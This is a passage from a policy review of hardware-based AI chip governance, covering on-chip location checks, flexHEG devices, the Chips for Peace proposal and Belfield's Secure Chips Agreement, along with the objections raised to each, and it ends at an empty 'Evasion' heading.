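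To earn the certificate, a manufacturer would have to show that officials could regularly check whether a chip had left its permitted region, or that the chip would become much less useful if it had. Either protection would have to be hard to defeat. The Bureau would certify each chip model once and could revoke the certificate if the protection failed. Burga wants the Bureau to set goals and let companies choose the technical solution, because it lacks the staff to write detailed specifications for technology that does not yet exist. The plan only tightens the rules for ordinary chips, so the controls would be no weaker than before if a security feature failed.

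Burga cites a 2016 rule as a precedent. It exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the owner encrypted it to a high standard, and all the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard. This shows that companies will build security features to reach a market. However, strong encryption was already widely available in 2016, while some of the chip features still need years of research.

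The easiest feature to add is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres between server and chip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. Indirect cable routes and processing time can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than a million dollars over several years. Burga notes that an owner can evade the check by disconnecting the chip, but the Bureau would then know where to look. The Chip Security Act would require this kind of check.

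Researchers disagree about whether chips with built-in limits should be sold to China. Burga rules out sales to China and Russia because a determined state might defeat the protections. CNAS would allow exports to successively riskier places as the features passed tests, and lower-risk Chinese customers might eventually qualify. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that governments might need extremely high confidence in the chips before relaxing existing controls. They think it more realistic that the features would spare other countries new restrictions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats chip licensing as a supplement to export controls. On these more cautious views, governable chips would mainly ease trade with countries between the two camps and change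 little for China.

### From export enforcement to agreements

CNAS proposed that the chips take on harder tasks as their security improved. Firmware updates would first add a simple operating licence, matching the terms of the export permit, to chips already approved for export to places with a high risk of smuggling. The next chips would be tamper-evident, so that interference would leave lasting marks for an inspector to find. Later generations would move towards tamper-proof designs, which would reduce the need for inspections. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to secure the hardware adequately.

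The United States would start by setting up a working group led by its standards agency, NIST, and discussing common standards with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Together, these countries could put the features into all the most advanced AI chips. The United States would also work with allies such as Britain and the European Union on wider agreements, for example on reporting large amounts of compute use. Governments could install the features early and leave them switched off until needed.

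This sequence puts the simplest tasks first, but it creates a political problem because foreign buyers would first encounter the technology as a way for Washington to enforce its own restrictions, and their governments would later have to accept it as a neutral guarantee. The report's plan for building confidence relies largely on security testing, which can show that a licence works as intended but gives buyers no say in who receives one. O'Gara and colleagues want access to large-scale computing to depend on "commonsense rules, agreed by democratic nations", which would involve several countries in writing the rules but exclude China.

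### A design for rivals

In *Interim Report* (August 2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues described a chip that states could use without trusting one another. They called the technology flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Two of the four authors worked at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder that commissioned the 2025 follow-up reports.

A flexHEG puts the AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor. All data and instructions pass through this processor, which can measure a training run, check its data, encrypt the results or block an operation. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the secrets inside and permanently disables the chip. The rules are software, so governments can change them as AI develops. Unlike an offline licence based on clock cycles, they could cap the FLOP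 used in training, require standard safety tests during large runs, or encrypt a model's weights so that it works only on other flexHEG chips.

To make the system acceptable to rivals, Petrie and colleagues proposed publishing the whole design and letting every party audit it. Owners could compile updates from the public code and review any information before it left the device. The chips could work in a data centre with no outside connection. No single government could change the rules, because an update would need signatures from an agreed number of parties.

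Aarne and Petrie worked out this last part in 2025. A small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would each have a public key built into the processor at assembly, and a new rule would need all their signatures. China could be an approver and block a rule that singled out its companies. Smaller states might share an approver. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, so nobody could keep using old ones indefinitely.

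If the approvers failed to agree before the rules expired, every flexHEG chip would lock. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the existing rules. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the laxer ones for its own data centres. If an extension needed a majority of three approvers, two could refuse and pressure the third. A permanent minimum set of rules that always let small clusters work would lower the stakes, but would be very hard to build into early versions.

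Participating states could use the chips in two ways. In a verification agreement, the chips would only report, and states would respond to violations by other means, such as leaving the agreement. In a ruleset agreement, the chips would automatically block forbidden training. Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable, even though a ruleset seems stronger. If one state stopped reporting, the others could drop the limits at once. Under a ruleset, a state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions could train freely while its rivals' chips remained restricted, and it could veto any change that would lift those restrictions.

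They also modelled whether two rival blocs would keep such an agreement. Suppose that each bloc values winning the AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, and that breaking the agreement first gives it a 75 per cent chance of winning. They found that a perceived risk of catastrophe of about 10 per cent in an uncontrolled race could be enough to keep both sides in. A simplified calculation shows why. Count the present balance as 1, and both defeat and catastrophe as 0. With a probability *c* of catastrophe, keeping the agreement is the better choice if:

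(1 − *c*) × 0.75 × 1.5 < 1

This holds when *c* is above about 11 per cent. But if victory is worth three times the present balance, the risk has to exceed 56 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on how much governments value winning, which nobody can measure and they have reason to conceal.

### Objections from buyers and manufacturers

A foreign government may reasonably distrust a chip that Washington can disable. Ansari points out that remote shutdown would give chip-producing states, above all the United States, a power over others that the IAEA has never had. The agency works with the consent of its members and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. CNAS replies that governable chips need no secret monitoring or hidden backdoor, because the owner knows what the chip reports. This addresses the fear of spying, but governments could still fear being cut off. Spreading the licence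 keys among several governments would address that concern, though so far this is only an idea.

People have suspected backdoors before. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. In December 2024 CNAS suggested a better model, Apple's Secure Enclave. This security module in iPhones protects the owner's privacy and deters theft. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an export licence protects the supplier against the chip's owner.

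Aarne and Petrie propose a new design for states that would not accept an existing one, even an open one. Engineers from rival countries would have to justify every choice in it to each other. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. One bloc's backdoor would then be useless without the other's cooperation. As a rough illustration, they suggest that this arrangement might raise the cost of the security features from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price.

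Factories would need supervision too, since a sound design does not help if someone alters the chips during production. Inspectors might examine one device in a thousand in detail. If 1,000 altered devices were in circulation, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of finding at least one. That is too low to rely on alone, so the plan adds on-site observers, independent testing and random allocation of chips to customers.

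In CSIS's *Trusted Chips*, Andreas Schumacher objects more broadly that talk of "trusted" chips confuses separate goals, such as protecting military electronics and stopping illegal exports, for which governments already have more specific tools. Security features also add cost, and some 70 to 80 per cent of the semiconductor market consists of devices such as sensors that cannot support them. That figure has little bearing on governable chips, because high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues.

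The overhead per chip is less certain. One of Petrie's later designs spreads 10,000 small licence-checking circuits across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or 0.5 per cent. Ansari doubts that circuits this small leave enough room for protection against skilled attackers. A sealed enclosure is easier to defend, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip to pass all its data through a second processor.

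Petrie judged from Nvidia's public documents that the H100 had the necessary security features, and that within a year a firmware update could add licensing to chips already in use. But owners have no reason to install an update that lets a regulator switch off their property. He suggested requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of future purchases or of the warranty. Those measures would work on a large cloud company, but a smuggler who already has the chips could keep the old firmware.

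For flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records. Owners would send some chips back for refitting, and inspectors would check that nobody was assembling the rest into large secret clusters. Aarne and Petrie expect the census to find most chips, because relatively few companies own them, but concede that it could not rule out hidden government data centres. They would probably exempt gaming chips. They think unregistered chips would matter less over time, because the most capable models would need far more computing power than those chips could provide.

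### How much of this exists

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, published the most systematic assessment in April 2026. He reviewed the proposals made since 2022 and sorted them into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. He rated each on a four-point scale of technical readiness. Some have two ratings because a simple version exists but a secure one does not.

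| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Export controls, on-site inspection, cloud billing records |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Counting FLOP on the chip, proof of training, flexHEGs, licences enforced by hardware |
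| Speculative | Only a concept | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

Ansari also judged how well each mechanism would suit domestic regulation, a bilateral agreement, a multilateral treaty and voluntary action by industry. A national regulator can do a lot with billing records and customer checks, but a treaty between rivals needs evidence that does not depend on trusting a company or its government. The mechanisms that would provide this evidence, such as on-chip counters and proof of training, are mostly in the third group. Several treaty plans, including Belfield's, rely on such mechanisms.

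The mismatch is only partial. Ansari considers on-site inspection one of the most important mechanisms for a treaty, and it is ready now. He also rates chip registries and power monitoring as useful for treaties, and neither requires a new chip. He based the ratings on his own reading of published work, without a panel of experts, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made undisclosed progress.

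A treaty may also not need tamper-proof hardware. Ansari expects that a state with advanced laboratories could defeat the protection on individual chips, but not cheaply on thousands of them. He therefore recommends the IAEA's approach, in which tampering must leave evidence that inspectors can find. This is less technically demanding, but it works only if the host country admits inspectors.

The schedule leaves little room for delay. Ansari takes CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for development and adds four years for the new chips to spread, so work begun in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. He expects the supplier states to lose control of advanced chipmaking between about 2032 and 2036, as production spreads and developers learn to train models across scattered sites. If the early date is right and development is slow, the chips would arrive after the suppliers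 could no longer require them. A treaty that took effect before the chips were ready would have to rely on registries, power readings and in-person inspections of data centres.

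## July 2024: Chips for Peace and its three linked commitments

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed giving states two reasons to join an agreement on AI. Members would share in the gains from AI, and states that refused the rules would lose access to advanced chips. Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI and a former OpenAI employee, published the essay in *Lawfare*, an American publication on law and national security. In an interview two weeks later, *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), he said that the essay mostly assembled ideas already in circulation. His model was "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's speech of December 1953, which led to the creation of the IAEA.

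Chips for Peace proposes that member states make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, such as an attacker using a model to engineer a pathogen or people losing control of an autonomous system. They would share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise gain little. They would also cooperate to keep high-risk AI systems, and the chips needed to build them, away from non-member states.

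### How the commitments support one another

A state that adopts strict safety rules alone may lose investment and skilled people to states with laxer ones, so O'Keefe wants all members to meet the same minimum standards. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release. The agreement would leave models without such capabilities to each government. For dangerous models, the standards would set out whether the developer could release them and with what safeguards. Governments would find the developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing, much as Egan and Heim had proposed.

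Most states have no frontier AI developers. If they joined the agreement, they would bear some of its costs, such as running a regulator and controlling the resale of chips, but it would make them safer from a catastrophe even if they stayed out. Benefit-sharing would give them a reason to join. The states that gain most from AI would have to contribute, and much of the help would go to poorer members in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

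Denying chips to non-members protects the other two commitments. If outsiders could buy all the chips they wanted, a developer could move abroad to escape the safety rules, or a rival government could build a system that members had agreed to hold back. But denial depends on benefit-sharing. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, O'Keefe called it unrealistic, and in some sense immoral, to expect other countries to go along with American wishes without an incentive.

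### A new COCOM

O'Keefe would start by formalizing the allies' existing cooperation on chip controls, so the group would at first resemble COCOM, the Cold War embargo body. The democratic allies would form its core because they and the United States together contribute more than 90 per cent of the chip supply chain's value.

Members could later extend the controls to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of models known to be dangerous. Export rules alone do not stop theft, so holders of such weights would also have to meet security standards.

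Non-members could still gain access to high-risk models on conditions that members set together. *Chips for Peace* also mentions a more speculative tool, chips that block certain uses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) develops this idea using flexHEGs, the sealed devices that Petrie and colleagues had designed. These could verify that buyers outside an agreement kept to permitted uses, so a state could receive some chips without joining.

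O'Keefe expected the allies to want procedures that "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", but he did not design any. Such procedures would have to handle cases like Washington's later decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China for a 25 per cent fee, while asking partners in Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain pact, to coordinate their own controls. The analyst Pablo Chavez, quoted in CEPA's *Pax Silica*, called this "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." Under COCOM's rule of unanimity, any ally could have blocked the sale, and adopting that rule again would require the United States to accept a foreign veto over its companies' exports.

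### Peer review and expulsion

States guard their control over their own AI industries, so O'Keefe does not expect them to accept direct regulation by an international body. Under the proposal, members would negotiate standards, a central organisation would publish them, and each member would apply them through its own laws, as in the Financial Action Task Force.

The organisation's experts would carry out inspections or evaluations, and members would review one another's compliance, as members of the Task Force do. The most influential members would also use their intelligence services, law enforcement and diplomacy to detect lapses and press for corrections. O'Keefe hopes that together these methods would produce adequate compliance. But members would not have equal power, because few states can match American intelligence and others may be unable to check its evidence.

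A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware and software, but it would keep the chips it already had. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that shared chip controls appear difficult to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

Expulsion is also a much weaker threat against suppliers than against buyers. Expelling the Netherlands would cut the remaining members off from their only source of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and if they expelled the United States, they would lose access to Nvidia and the largest cloud companies. The United States would be the hardest member to punish, even though its compliance matters most because it has most of the leading AI developers.

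In O'Keefe's view, the scheme works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government might instead build frontier systems itself for national security, or regulate a favoured company leniently. Its regulator would then have to restrain its own government, and foreign reviewers would need access to secret projects. O'Keefe treats state development as an unsolved problem, and Trager and colleagues left military AI out of their certification scheme.

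### The price of membership

O'Keefe wants the receiving countries to take the lead in deciding what they would find attractive. His suggestions include subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity for running them, training and cash. He also warns that a state might accept the help, leave the agreement and keep what it had received. The forms of help differ greatly in this respect:

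| What a member receives | What it keeps if it leaves |
|---|---|
| Access to a model over the internet | Nothing, because the provider can end the service |
| Training and technical help | The skills |
| A local data centre | The chips |
| A copy of a model's weights | The model, permanently |
| Cash | Whatever donors have already paid |

India's use of a Canadian-supplied reactor for its 1974 nuclear test gives reason for caution. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, by Uppsala University peace researcher Sophia Hatz and a co-author, points out that Eisenhower's initiative sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases.

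Donors would therefore be safest giving access over the internet, but this leaves the recipient most dependent on them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) warns that leading AI states could break their promises once other countries relied on the benefits. Donors might also demand that recipients use only the donor's cloud services or refrain from developing competing models. A donor that can cut off a state for breaking the agreement can just as easily threaten one that has kept it. In principle, the group could expel a donor that stopped contributing, but it could hardly do without a major chip supplier.

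Both the inspections and the benefits would need funding. O'Keefe notes that arms control bodies have long struggled for money. The record on foreign aid is also discouraging. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023. AI profits are another possible source. In 2019 O'Keefe and others proposed a "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Dennis and colleagues expect companies and shareholders to resist. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed O'Keefe, mentioned the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which provides for sharing the revenue from deep-sea mining in international waters, though no such mining had yet taken place.

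The bargain is also less attractive if states can get similar benefits without joining. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues observed that most of the world could use freely downloadable models close to the frontier, and that leading models were getting cheaper to use. Cost was still a serious barrier for many people, since a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost 240 dollars a year, at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. But a government that can download a good model may not accept inspections in return for a discount on a slightly better one. A local data centre would be a stronger inducement, but donors would find it much harder to take back than a discount.

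American donors may ask what they get in return. *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a supportive commentary in the law journal Harvard JOLT Digest, warns that poorer states could use the technology without contributing, or turn it against the United States and its allies. It answers that China might otherwise make a similar offer and build its own alliance. O'Keefe shares this concern, and told Frazier and colleagues of a saying that China brings a hospital when it visits, while the United States brings a lecture.

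### Objections from developing countries

Frazier also asked whether the plan was a new form of colonialism, with rich countries keeping control of AI and promising to share the gains later. O'Keefe took the charge seriously and said it was why he had placed benefit-sharing ahead of non-proliferation. He also argued that the existing course was unjust, since the countries leading in AI stood to get most of the gains while the whole world bore the risk of catastrophe. This is a good argument for sharing the gains, but it does not show that the supplier states should decide which risks justify a restriction.

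Criticism on behalf of developing countries has mostly concerned chip controls in general. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* warns that American restrictions aimed mainly at China can affect developing countries worldwide. It gives the example of India, which once had to wait for an American licence to import a mid-powered Cray supercomputer. At a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*, panellists put Brazil's share of global computing power at 0.2 per cent and debated whether such countries need their own data centres or could rely on remote access.

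Effoduh, Eze and Ufot offer four tests of fairness to the Global South in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*: who receives the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether local capacity grows. *Chips for Peace* does reasonably well on the first two in principle, because the richest AI states would pay, although it doesn't specify how much. It lists local capacity only as one option. O'Keefe wants poorer states to help shape the whole package from the beginning, which would give them a voice, but if the group starts as a new COCOM, the suppliers will have agreed on the export rules before most recipients join.

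### Chips and uranium

O'Keefe compares advanced chips to highly enriched uranium because control over a scarce input lets suppliers set conditions on its use. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Uranium is used mainly for weapons and electricity, while people use various kinds of chips in products ranging from phones to game consoles. He told Frazier and colleagues that uranium is also dangerous to carry around, so restricting it imposes much less on the public than restricting computing power would.

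Nuclear suppliers can also rely on a physical distinction, because a power reactor can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessed plutonium, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) explains. The United States therefore has arrangements with nearly 50 countries that receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. Hatz argues that AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material. Tests for dangerous capabilities can distinguish between models, but a supplier must approve a chip sale before the buyer has trained the model.

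RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* disputes the contrast, noting that most nuclear proliferation crises were disagreements about where the line between peaceful and dangerous use lay. Nuclear inspectors could still measure how far a state had enriched its uranium, whereas there is no comparably reliable measure of how dangerous an AI system is.

A more fundamental objection is that suppliers may be unable to keep control of chips. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere. Smuggling, Chinese production and better algorithms all weaken the suppliers' control, so export controls can delay the technology's spread but cannot permanently stop it. Hatz's review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance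 Research* (2025), adds that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

*Chips for Peace* could work even if its members' advantage in chips were temporary, provided the advantage lasted long enough for them to agree on standards and build a working inspection system. O'Keefe notes that nuclear inspections took decades to develop. Hatz suggests relying less on hardware and more on "if-then commitments", under which developers may continue unless tests reveal one of the dangerous capabilities agreed in advance. O'Keefe's safety standards would work similarly. Rival states might accept such commitments more readily if they were not backed by control over chips, but a state that refused would face less pressure.

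### Who may join

Membership would be open to most states willing to accept all three commitments. O'Keefe did not decide whether to admit only democracies. He noted that China had shown some openness to preventing AI competition from causing a catastrophe, and was also trying to build an independent chip industry. If China succeeded, he wrote, excluding it would seriously weaken the scheme, because states expelled by the group could buy from Chinese suppliers and the threat to withhold chips would lose much of its force.

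The Harvard JOLT Digest responds to the same problem with a broader rule that would include countries that could become technologically independent, even if they are not fully like-minded, because leaving them out could produce rival blocs and a new cold war. It also recognises the danger of sharing sensitive knowledge with adversaries.

O'Keefe's argument for admitting China becomes strongest once China no longer needs the allies' chips. China would then join as a supplier, much as it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and would have little to fear from expulsion. The allies would have more to bargain with if they made the offer earlier, but they would have to sell China the chips they were withholding.

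China might also refuse. Hatz reviews a study by Boudreaux and colleagues of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only later, when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from acquiring the bomb. If the United States and its allies wrote a club's rules before inviting China to join, the Chinese government could reasonably see the club as another attempt to preserve American dominance.

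## The Secure Chips Agreement: import rights for states that pass inspection

In September 2024, two months after *Chips for Peace*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge finished a much longer plan that makes a state's AI chip imports depend on the result of an inspection. He posted it online in July 2025. An International AI Agency would set safety rules for frontier AI and check whether states followed them. Members of a treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large numbers of advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The Future of Life Institute supported the work with a $15,000 grant, and its summary, *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), already contains the main rule that only countries with a verifiable commitment to safe practices may build up large amounts of compute.

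### What the agency would check

The agency's rules would develop from national law. Belfield describes duties that governments could gradually place on developers. A developer would notify its government before a frontier training run, and later would also submit a risk assessment and perhaps wait for approval. It would protect the model's weights from theft. The largest data centres would send anonymised usage reports to auditors. Independent testers would examine each frontier model, and a regulator could delay its release. A government could enforce these duties at home by stopping a company that ignored them from assembling a large cluster.

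Such rules could be demanding even for the states that supply the chips. Belfield cites a scale from the research institute RAND with five levels of security for model weights. He reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. If the agency had existed then and required that level, it would have had to find the United States non-compliant.

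The agency would set and monitor standards, promote research and help more countries gain access to AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Belfield's agency would be more intrusive than the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, though he calls the difference one of degree. Their organization would certify a state's regulator, while his would monitor companies and computing clusters, and might eventually inspect them itself.

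Belfield would build the agency gradually from existing cooperation. National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test frontier models, would share their methods through an international network. Governments would turn these methods into common standards at the AI summits they had held since 2023. The agency would start monitoring by comparing companies' published promises with outside testers' findings. It would then try out remote checks and finally send inspectors into data centres.

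That last step could take a long time. The IAEA began work in 1957, but its members settled on a model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, about thirteen years later. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2026 would reach the same point around 2039. Ansari estimated that the supplier states would lose control of advanced chipmaking between about 2032 and 2036. Unless the agency developed much faster than the IAEA, it would be ready to inspect only after the threat to withhold chips had lost most of its force.

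Critics of an IAEA for AI had already raised other objections, arguing that governments did not agree on the danger of AI as they had on that of nuclear weapons, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA itself had failed. Belfield answers the point about intangibility well. He wrote that if the trend continued, a frontier training run in 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, which would be hard to hide. He also notes that 92 per cent of UN members belong to the IAEA and that most assessments of it are favourable. He responds to the point about disagreement by arguing that tests of new models will show how dangerous they are. Tests can narrow the dispute, but two governments may accept the same result and still disagree about how much risk to take.

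### The nuclear model

Belfield took the link between inspection and trade from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments signed in 1968. In his reading, the article bars exports of nuclear material and equipment to states that have not been found compliant with IAEA safeguards. The treaty text, published by the UN's disarmament office as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, is less strict. It allows the sale if safeguards cover the nuclear material involved. His agreement therefore differs from its model in an important respect:

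| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | International Atomic Energy Agency | International AI Agency |
| Restricted exports | Nuclear material and specialised equipment | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips |
| Condition for a sale | Safeguards cover the nuclear material | The agency has found the importing state compliant |
| States exempt from the duty to accept inspection | The five nuclear-weapon states | None |

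Judging the whole state closes a loophole. If the condition applied only to the chips sold, a government could obey the rules in the data centre that inspectors visited and train a dangerous model elsewhere. But the wider condition also punishes more people, because a single careless developer could cause every hospital and university in the country to lose access to new large clusters.

On paper, suppliers would have to meet the same standards as their customers, unlike the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But as in O'Keefe's plan, the other members could hardly punish the United States.

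The agreement would cover only the most advanced data-centre chips and the equipment for making them. Sastry and colleagues, including Belfield, estimated that such chips made up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, and less than 1 per cent of high-end chips. Most of the world's chip trade would continue as before. However, the estimate counts a cheap sensor chip and an H100 equally, so it is a poor guide to the economic value of the restricted trade. Sastry and colleagues also see no fundamental obstacle to training models on many linked gaming chips, although this would be less efficient. If developers learned to do it well, the agreement would have to cover consumer products or accept a large gap.

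### One order through four phases

Belfield divides the agreement into four phases. To illustrate them, suppose that a Gulf state's national AI company orders 50,000 H100s. The scale is realistic, since in November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $34,000, so the order would cost $1.7 billion. If the chips averaged 30 per cent of their top speed during training, as Sastry and colleagues assume, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 78 days.

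In Phase 1, each advanced chip would receive a unique identity number, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a chip registry. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. This is plausible for tracking production, since TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, but less convincing for tracking chips after they are sold. TSMC would report making the Gulf state's 50,000 chips, and Nvidia would report selling them, but the buyer is not one of the six companies. If the buyer secretly passed 5,000 chips to a trader, the registry would still list all 50,000 as the buyer's property.

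Governments would also share summary figures on large data centres and cloud jobs, because developers can rent chips instead of buying them. At this stage the Gulf company would still need any export licence the United States required, but the registry would add no new conditions.

**Phase 2** would add a chain of custody and random audits. The registry would also show who was responsible for each chip at every stage, and the last recorded holder would have to answer for a missing one. Each company between the factory and the data centre would then have a reason to check its customers. Auditors would choose chips at random from the registry, so this phase cannot work without Phase 1. If 5,000 of the 50,000 chips were missing, auditors who checked 44 would have a 99 per cent chance of discovering a missing chip. The Gulf company had signed for the chips, so it could not simply blame the trader.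 Belfield does not specify a penalty. Fining a foreign state company may be difficult, so suppliers would probably have to refuse its next order.

**Phase 3** would add security features to the chips themselves. Members make all the latest AI chips, so they could require built-in location checks, protection for model weights, or remote shutdown. These features would depend on the earlier phases, because a chip's location is useful evidence only if the registry shows where the chip should be, and inspectors would still have to look for tampering. Belfield puts this phase third because the technology needs years of work, though research would continue during the first two phases.

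The Gulf company's 5,000 missing chips might now reveal that they had moved, or stop working when their licences ran out. Suppliers could also offer the company a type of chip Belfield describes, which has a limit on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The limit would make it hard to link thousands of them for a frontier training run. Members might sell these chips to a state they did not trust with ordinary ones.

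The first three phases improve export controls but do not require anyone to develop AI safely. Under them, the Gulf state could train any model it liked, as long as the chips stayed in their approved locations.

**Phase 4: withholding chips from non-participants.** Members would refuse large orders from states outside the agency or in breach of its rules. To receive its chips, the Gulf state would have to join the agency, regulate its developers and accept monitoring. If the agency found that a company had started a frontier run without notifying the regulator, members would hold back the order until the state had corrected the problem. Members would need the registry and audits to know how many chips the state already had, and a working agency to judge the state's conduct. They could withhold chips without phase 3, but its on-chip features would help them stop smugglers from supplying the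 state.

Refusing to sell a state more chips would affect its future orders more than the chips it already has. Belfield relies on the speed of progress, since a state that cannot buy new chips soon falls behind. Epoch AI calculates that the H100 of 2022 did seventeen times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's leading chip of 2016. At that rate, a new chip does about four times as much per dollar as one three years older. Losing access to new chips would seriously hurt a country that wanted to remain competitive, but a state that had already received 50,000 H100s could finish its 10^26 FLOP run in 78 days without buying any more.

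Belfield also sets no limit for the "large quantities" of chips that the rule would restrict. The reporting threshold for clusters in President Biden's executive order corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s. Under that threshold, the Gulf state could buy all 50,000 chips without passing an inspection. The 1,000-chip licensing threshold suggested by Trager and colleagues would cover this purchase, but it would also cover many data centres that could never train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

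Belfield points out that governments need not commit to the agreement yet. They have other reasons to tighten export controls, and doing so would keep the option of a safety agreement open. This makes the plan easy to begin, but governments could complete the first three phases and never start the fourth.

The United States has so far based actual chip exports to the Gulf on different criteria. In July 2026 it stopped requiring licences for AI chip exports to the government of the United Arab Emirates and to approved companies there. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, attributes this to the country's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. The law firm Baker McKenzie adds the country's commitment to effective export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security also noted that the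 Emirates had reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. These reasons concern the alliance, money and the security of the technology, not how Emirati developers test their models.

### Why suppliers and importers might agree

Belfield's main argument to supplier states such as Japan is that they have little reason to sell chips and equipment to "compute havens", countries that would attract AI developers with weak regulation, much as tax havens attract companies with low taxes. If Japan made its developers assess risks and wait for approval before large training runs, a competitor in a haven could skip these steps and release its model sooner. Criminals could then steal that model and use it in a cyberattack that also harms people in Japan.

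The danger is greater for AI than for most regulated industries, because customers can use a distant data centre over the internet. Sastry and colleagues list "regulatory flight" as an open problem for compute rules and warn that customers may prefer the cloud providers least able to monitor them. But a haven would need tens of thousands of chips, so suppliers could prevent one much more easily than governments can stop a company from registering in a tax haven.

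The argument depends on the suppliers regulating their own developers. If a supplier has no binding rules of its own, it has little reason to fear that a haven will undercut it. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, six months before Belfield posted his paper. The United States could itself become the haven that its partners worried about.

Suppliers would also lose sales. In the invented example, Nvidia would give up 1.7 billion dollars so that other countries' citizens would be safer too. The agreement needs the active participation of only the few supplier states, and a buyer they refused could not easily find equivalent chips elsewhere, unlike buyers in most industries. Belfield attributes these states' existing cooperation on export controls to concern about China and to their alliances with the United States, and he expects the same motives to help bring them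 into the agreement.

Once the suppliers had set up the agreement, importing states would have to join to keep buying the best chips, even if they had not wanted such rules. States with their own safety laws would also gain some protection from havens with weaker rules. Common standards would help their companies, which could submit one set of tests instead of a separate set for each country where they sell their models.

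Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private project, and suggests that membership of the Secure Chips Agreement might be a condition for joining. An ally that stayed out of the agreement could then lose both its chip supply and its place in the project.

### Evasion

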